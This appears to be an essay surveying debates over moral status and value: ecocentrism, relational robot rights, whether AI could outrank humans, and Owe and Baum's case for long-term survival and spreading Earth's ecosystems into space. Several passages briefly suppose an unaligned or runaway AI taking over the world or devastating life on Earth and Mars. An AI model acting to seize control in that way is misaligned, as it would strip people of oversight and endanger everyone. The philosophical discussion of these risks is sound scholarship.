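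Ecocentrism isn't alone in lacking a rule for conflicts, though. Most people have no formula for trading liberty against safety, yet they value both. Newman's other, more serious objection is that philosophers usually explain why something matters by pointing to its consciousness, its interests or a welfare that others can harm, and an ecosystem has none of these. Ecocentrists can reply that value has other sources, but then they have to show what those are. Newman accepts that people may value ecosystems for their own sake, but thinks this gives reasons only to those who share the attitude.

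Owe raised an objection to omnism in 2019. If everything has equal value, there may be no basis for preferring any action to any other, which is close to saying that nothing matters. When a house burns down, for example, the world loses a house but gains ash and smoke, which are also things. Omnists answer that some things have more value than others. Davison gives more value to complex objects, and Freya Mathews considers both complexity and interconnection. This gives them a reason to put out the fire, but it relies almost entirely on complexity. It isn't obvious why complexity should be good, since a complicated tax code isn't better for its own sake than a simple one.

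### The relational approach

Coeckelbergh, the survey's third author, thinks theories based on a trait such as sentience require knowledge that people can't have, since nobody can check directly whether a robot feels. He proposes looking instead at how the robot appears to the people who deal with it and at its place in their social life. David Gunkel, another philosopher of technology, similarly argues that a thing's moral status depends on how people treat it. Owe and colleagues leave this approach mostly outside their scheme because existing work on it can be read as being about extrinsic value, the kind a thing has for some reason other than its own sake.

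Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that the relational approach puts humans back at the centre. A robot's standing depends on how humans see and treat it, and what goes on inside it seems not to matter. Sætra gives the example of Paro, a robotic seal. If someone grows fond of one Paro, that may create duties to it but not to the others from the same factory. If the others count because people *could* grow fond of them, the theory again bases standing on traits. And if fondness is enough, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away* may have moral standing too.

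Sætra doesn't think a human-centred theory is necessarily bad, and agrees that this one lets nonhumans count. But it suits Owe's purposes poorly, because an unnamed hen in a shed of 50,000 would seem to have a weaker claim than Wilbur, even if she suffers more. A relationalist could give the good answer that everyone who buys eggs has a relationship with that hen and ought to notice it. But the obvious reason they ought to notice it is that the hen can suffer, which is a fact about the hen rather than about the relationship.

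### Whether AI could outrank people

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (*Ethics*, April 2026), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask what would follow if AI systems had the traits that philosophers care about. They start from the common principle that beings who can deliberate consciously at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and add the prediction that AI systems will soon have this ability. They don't endorse the prediction, but they think it is not unreasonable. If such systems are numerous and want things that people don't, humans could lose the priority they usually take for granted.

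People often explain why a human matters more than an ant by pointing to the human's richer mind. The essay's two authors point out that the same reasoning would rank an AI system with a still richer mind above humans. It would be suspiciously convenient if the scale stopped at humans. The authors disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that leads to that conclusion.

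A fairly modest way to revise the principles is to grant AI systems equal rights. This alone would make them humanity's equals, not its superiors. To rank humans lower, one must also add up interests across individuals or give richer minds greater weight, and a defender of equal rights can refuse to do either. The voting problem would remain, because AI systems could still outnumber humans.

Others reject the prediction. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a papal address to AI scientists on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) repeated his view that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and feel neither joy nor pain. If that's true, a hedonist would conclude that current AI systems aren't valuable for their own sake. An omnist, or a biocentrist who thought software could be alive, could still hold that they are.

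The Pope also warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He fears this would obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity", as Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports. This is a good reason not to let a company blame its chatbot for what the company did, but a weaker reason to deny AI systems every kind of protection, because the law can forbid cruelty to a dog and still make the owner pay when the dog bites someone.

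## The distant future and the spread of ecosystems into space

In *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Owe and Baum look beyond animals that are alive now or will be soon, to a time when Earth can no longer support life.

They start with the word "sustainable", which only describes whether something can continue. A sprinter's pace is unsustainable, and nobody thinks that is wrong. People who treat sustainability as a good thing therefore need to explain what people should be able to sustain, why, for how long, and how much effort it is worth. The Brundtland Report, an influential 1987 UN report, says each generation should meet its needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. It clearly means human generations, but it doesn't specify how many.

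Owe and Baum found that work on AI and sustainability rarely answers these questions. They searched Google Scholar in September 2021 and classified 82 relevant publications. Of these, 56 valued only humans for their own sake, 10 valued nonhumans too, and 16 were too unclear to classify. Seventy-four of the 82 publications gave no time scale, and none specified how much effort to make. Of the 84 sets of AI principles that Jobin and colleagues had gathered, 11 mentioned sustainability, and 9 of those gave no time scale.

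The finding about time scales is more reliable than the finding about values, because a paper either gives a time period or doesn't. To decide what a paper values, Owe and Baum had to interpret vague phrases, and they usually read the abstract and introduction and skimmed the rest. They were sometimes generous, as when they counted a European statement of principles as valuing nonhumans because it refers to "the basic preconditions for life on our planet", although its drafters may have been thinking of human survival.

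### The argument for the long term

Owe and Baum answer their own questions in favour of nonhumans, the distant future and a great deal of effort. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some nonhumans have intrinsic value, as well as humans.
2. A thing's value doesn't depend on when it exists. A person in the year 22021 matters as much as a person in 2021.
3. The Sun is slowly growing hotter and will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years.
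4. After that, anything that comes from Earth can survive only in space, and getting there takes an advanced technological civilisation.
5. So people who want what is valuable to last should keep civilisation intact.

They disagree with each other about which nonhumans have intrinsic value, but the argument only needs some to have it.

To support equality across time, Owe and Baum appeal to a "veil of ignorance". Someone choosing how to treat different periods, without knowing which one they will live in, would want each to count equally. This is a good reason not to bury nuclear waste where it will leak in 5,000 years, but a weaker reason to make sure that anyone is alive then. Whoever chooses behind the veil will live at some time, so the test compares people who will exist. If a pandemic killed everybody next year, nobody would exist in 22021 to be worse off.

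The argument therefore also needs the premise that it is good for the future to contain valuable things, not just bad to mistreat those it does contain. Many people accept this premise, but it doesn't follow from equality across time. An ecocentrist needs it less than most, at least to justify keeping Earth's life going, because the end of the living world would be the loss of something that already exists.

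Action is urgent because nuclear war, pandemics, global warming and other threats could end civilisation long before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. That is about a billion years away, more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. It may be long enough for another technological species to evolve if humans die out, though it would be unwise to count on that.

### Sustaining and optimising

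Owe and Baum distinguish sustaining something, which means keeping it going in at least a minimal form, from optimising it, which means making it as good as it can be. A society that lived forever on just enough food, clothing and shelter would satisfy the Brundtland definition, but they think it would waste an enormous opportunity. Sustaining life from Earth requires only a small settlement in space before Earth becomes uninhabitable, while optimising requires people to expand into space sooner and on a much larger scale, and to fill the universe with whatever has intrinsic value.

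Someone who values only people, someone who values forests, and someone who values happy software minds should all want to prevent a nuclear war, because none of them gets what they want if civilisation collapses for good. Norton's claim that human-centred and nature-centred ethics support the same policies works better here than it did for the beetle in the valley. But once people can spread through the universe, the three will disagree about what to fill it with. They may disagree even earlier, since a settlement of 10,000 people could live on crops grown under lamps and have no room for elephants.

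Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, ask whether people should replace humanity with something better in every morally relevant respect if everyone would die as a result. They ask the same about all life on Earth. Anyone who simply wants as much value as possible seems bound to say yes, which is an alarming implication of optimising. As a compromise, Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for the life that is here and optimising the rest of the reachable universe. Optimisers would give up very little, because the Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars. But they would still give up something, and Baum and Owe call their case strong but not definitive. Baum's *Publications* page lists Baum as the sole author of the version published in *Futures* in April 2026.

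Owe and Baum think advanced AI could help people expand into space and deal with threats such as global warming and pandemics, but it could also be a threat itself if a runaway system took over the world. This creates a dilemma about how fast to build it, because careful design takes time, and meanwhile people would face the other threats without its help. Owe and Baum suggest using other means, including simpler AI, to reduce those threats and buy time. They also mention a proposal for a moderately powerful AI "nanny" that would protect humanity while people decided what to do next, but a badly designed nanny could itself cause a catastrophe.

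Baum and Owe compare such technology to a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but grants only one wish and can't do its own moral reasoning. If people wished for human flourishing alone, forests would survive only where people had a use for them. Nobody could revise the wish afterward, the way a committee can revise a code of AI ethics that omits animals.

### Owe's case for greening the universe

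Owe herself would like ecosystems to spread into space. She explains why in *Greening the Universe*, a 2023 chapter in the collection *Reclaiming Space* that gives her views rather than GCRI's. Her 2018 paper on space was mainly about how humans could survive beyond Earth. In the chapter, her priority is to protect Earth's ecosphere, meaning its living things and their surroundings as one evolving whole, with a past and a possible future. She also sees intrinsic value in the wellbeing of individual organisms, but places the ecosphere at the highest level.

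Owe gives many reasons for starting from ecocentrism. Some are personal: she spends time in wild nature every day and finds that the view fits her experience. The reason she calls the simplest is that, as far as anyone knows, what has happened on Earth is so extraordinary that people should value all of it, not only a fraction. This supports protecting Earth better than it supports making more Earths, since each new one would make living worlds less rare. But she imagines "weird and beautiful Earths" that begin with Earth's ecosystems and become different from one another, not replicas. Their variety would be part of their value, so she relies on the disputed claim that diversity is good for its own sake.

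Ecocentrism alone doesn't imply that anyone should leave Earth, so Owe gives further reasons for spreading ecosystems into space. She argues that an asteroid, a supervolcano, a nuclear war or an unaligned AI could devastate life here, and that life in several places would be harder to destroy. She also holds that where something exists matters no more to its value than when it exists, so a meadow on Mars would be worth as much as the same meadow in Norway. Space has room for far more meadows than Earth, and for far longer. Finally, she wants life to flourish and not merely survive.

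Mautner (2009) supports spreading life to other solar systems on the basis of "panbiotic ethics", which values life itself. Sending microbes might be enough to keep life going, but Owe defends spreading whole ecosystems because she thinks flourishing requires them. People could terraform some planets, altering them so that life from Earth can survive there, and leave billions of others as they are. Or they could build habitats from scratch. This would spare the planets and might be cheaper, and the habitats could move away from danger.

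In either case, Owe rules out taking a random collection of species or favouring humans over the rest. She writes that the needs of all parties must be met "to a roughly equal extent". It is hard to see how a habitat could do this for both a wolf and a deer, since wolves eat deer.

She also asks how a vast future with only one kind of being, whether human, posthuman or AI, could be better than one with trillions of kinds. A hedonist can easily answer that it would be better if the one kind were happier. Owe's question is more persuasive to people who already value other things besides pleasure.

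Many environmentalists oppose settling space because they recognise in it the attitude that damaged Earth. Owe agrees that talk of conquering the universe, or of escaping a ruined planet, is anthropocentric. But she thinks it would be wrong to deny life a future because of the damage a few human generations did, much as it is wrong to blame every human equally for the environmental crisis. She calls the refusal to settle space anthropocentric too.

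This is a good answer to the objection that humanity doesn't deserve to spread, but a poor one to the prediction that people will wreck the next planet too, since that prediction doesn't depend on what people deserve. Owe's conditions for expansion address the prediction better. She wants people to reduce the risks they have created on Earth before they expand, partly so that they don't take the causes of the environmental crisis with them. A settlement must also be able to sustain itself, since one that relied on supplies from Earth would be vulnerable to any disaster here.

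Owe also says that optimising is a reason to expand sooner. This need not conflict with putting Earth's problems first, because a delay of a century loses only one ten-millionth of a billion years. If every year is worth about the same, and waiting a century lowers the chance of losing everything by one in a million, the expected gain from waiting is ten times the loss.

### Animal suffering

A cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of her young live to breed. Most of the others starve, fall ill or get eaten. Anyone who fills a new ocean with cod also creates these deaths. Theologians ask why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature, and Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks people who plan new ecosystems should ask themselves the same question.

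In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, Gary O'Brien (2022) argues against directed panspermia, which is sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that a biosphere will evolve. O'Brien argues that suffering is a predictable result of evolution, and that the creators of such a world would have duties to its inhabitants that they couldn't fulfil. In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) call for a temporary moratorium, because seeding a planet may be irreversible and nobody can yet predict the long-term result.

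Owe lists minimising suffering among the challenges of building a new Earth, and she isn't defending this kind of seeding. The designers of a habitat could leave out parasites and choose animals that have few young. They could also correct their mistakes more easily than people who had sent microbes to another star.

But Owe wants ecosystems that evolve, and evolution may undo the designers' work. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper that cites her chapter, argues that natural selection favours pain because it steers animals away from injury and other dangers. People could keep intervening forever, but the result would be more like a zoo than a wild ecosystem. They could instead send plants and fungi without animals. Many ecocentrists might accept that, but it wouldn't fully reassure Owe, who strongly suspects that sentience or something like it exists throughout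 much of nature. If she is right, a forest may contain more suffering, as well as more value, than most people think.

She could reply instead that a flourishing ecosystem is worth the suffering in it, since she ranks the ecosphere above the wellbeing of its members. Regan would object to this as he did to ecocentrism on Earth. The draft calls it presumptuous to decide that animals should live for the sake of something that makes no difference to how their lives feel to them.

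A person can oppose creating new wild ecosystems because of the suffering in them and still protect the ones on Earth. Someone might object that if suffering is a reason not to create ecosystems, it must also be a reason to destroy existing ones, which is absurd. The draft has a convincing answer, which is that although it is wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon, it doesn't follow that anyone should kill orphans.

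The strength of the objection depends on facts that nobody has. A cod that dies on its first day may not feel anything, and the survivors' longer lives may be good. Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, finds compelling reasons to spread life by directed panspermia, because life on Earth will eventually end. But he thinks the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, and argues for caution. Owe can accept the same advice without giving up much, because little would be lost by waiting.

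### Lifeless worlds

Terraforming Mars would also destroy a landscape that took billions of years to form. Holmes Rolston, who defended the value of species, also sees value in the natural processes that shape lifeless planets, because the same creative forces produced everything else, including life on Earth. Baum and Owe attribute a similar view to the space ethicist Tony Milligan. They say he also criticizes judging other worlds by Earth-based ideas of value as geocentric.

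Owe endorses efforts to extend environmental concern to space, but puts nature from Earth first where the two conflict. Baum and Owe defend this priority. They argue that because it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. But someone could consistently oppose both changes, because making Earth lifeless would kill everything on it, while leaving Mars lifeless kills nothing.

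The charge of geocentrism is awkward for Owe because she objects to favouring humans merely for being human, and favouring nature merely because it comes from Earth would be the same mistake. She avoids it if she prefers a meadow to a Martian plain because the meadow is alive. But she says that her ethic's primary obligation is to the story of life *from Earth*, which would seem to put Earth's microbes ahead of any Martian ones. She adds that "special considerations" apply to extraterrestrial life but doesn't say what they are.

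In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) argues against the idea that other planets are an untouched wilderness. Meteorites carry material from one planet to another, and humans are as much a product of the solar system as meteorites are. This is a good reply to the view that a human footprint spoils a planet simply by being human. But it doesn't show that people may do whatever meteorites do, since a large enough meteorite can cause a mass extinction. Likavčan still sees good reasons to conserve particular places, especially for science.

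There are so many planets that people could set most of them aside as parks and still have plenty on which to establish ecosystems. That is consistent with Owe's remark about leaving billions of them as they are. It fits less well with optimising, because an ecosystem might have flourished on each planet that people leave alone.

### Whether expansion makes catastrophe more likely

The political scientist Daniel Deudney disputes the claim that settling space would make life safer. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan, 2024) reviews Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) and sets out his main worries. Weapons in space could make nuclear war more likely, and building and running space infrastructure could push the world towards a single authoritarian government. People who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, and a Mars colony might eventually go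 to war with Earth. Deudney concludes that people should put off ambitious expansion for at least several centuries.

Milligan doubts that anyone can predict the outcome so confidently. Directing an asteroid at Earth takes much the same technology as deflecting one, so the danger may peak and then decline. He also points out that research on Venus helped scientists recognise the greenhouse effect on Earth, and thinks giving up large-scale space activity could deprive them of similar insights. But he admits that uncertainty might favour Deudney's position, because the possible harm is so great that it could be wise to put safety first.

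Owe could accept Deudney's timetable. A few centuries are short compared with a billion years, and she already wants people to deal with the risks on Earth before they expand. His worry about Mars is harder for her to accommodate. A colony that needs food from Earth can't attack it without endangering itself, but it also couldn't survive Earth's destruction. Once the colony can feed itself, as Owe requires, it is more likely to survive a disaster on Earth but also more dangerous to Earth. A colony also protects against some disasters better than others. An asteroid that hits Earth won't hit Mars as well, but an unaligned AI might be able to reach both.
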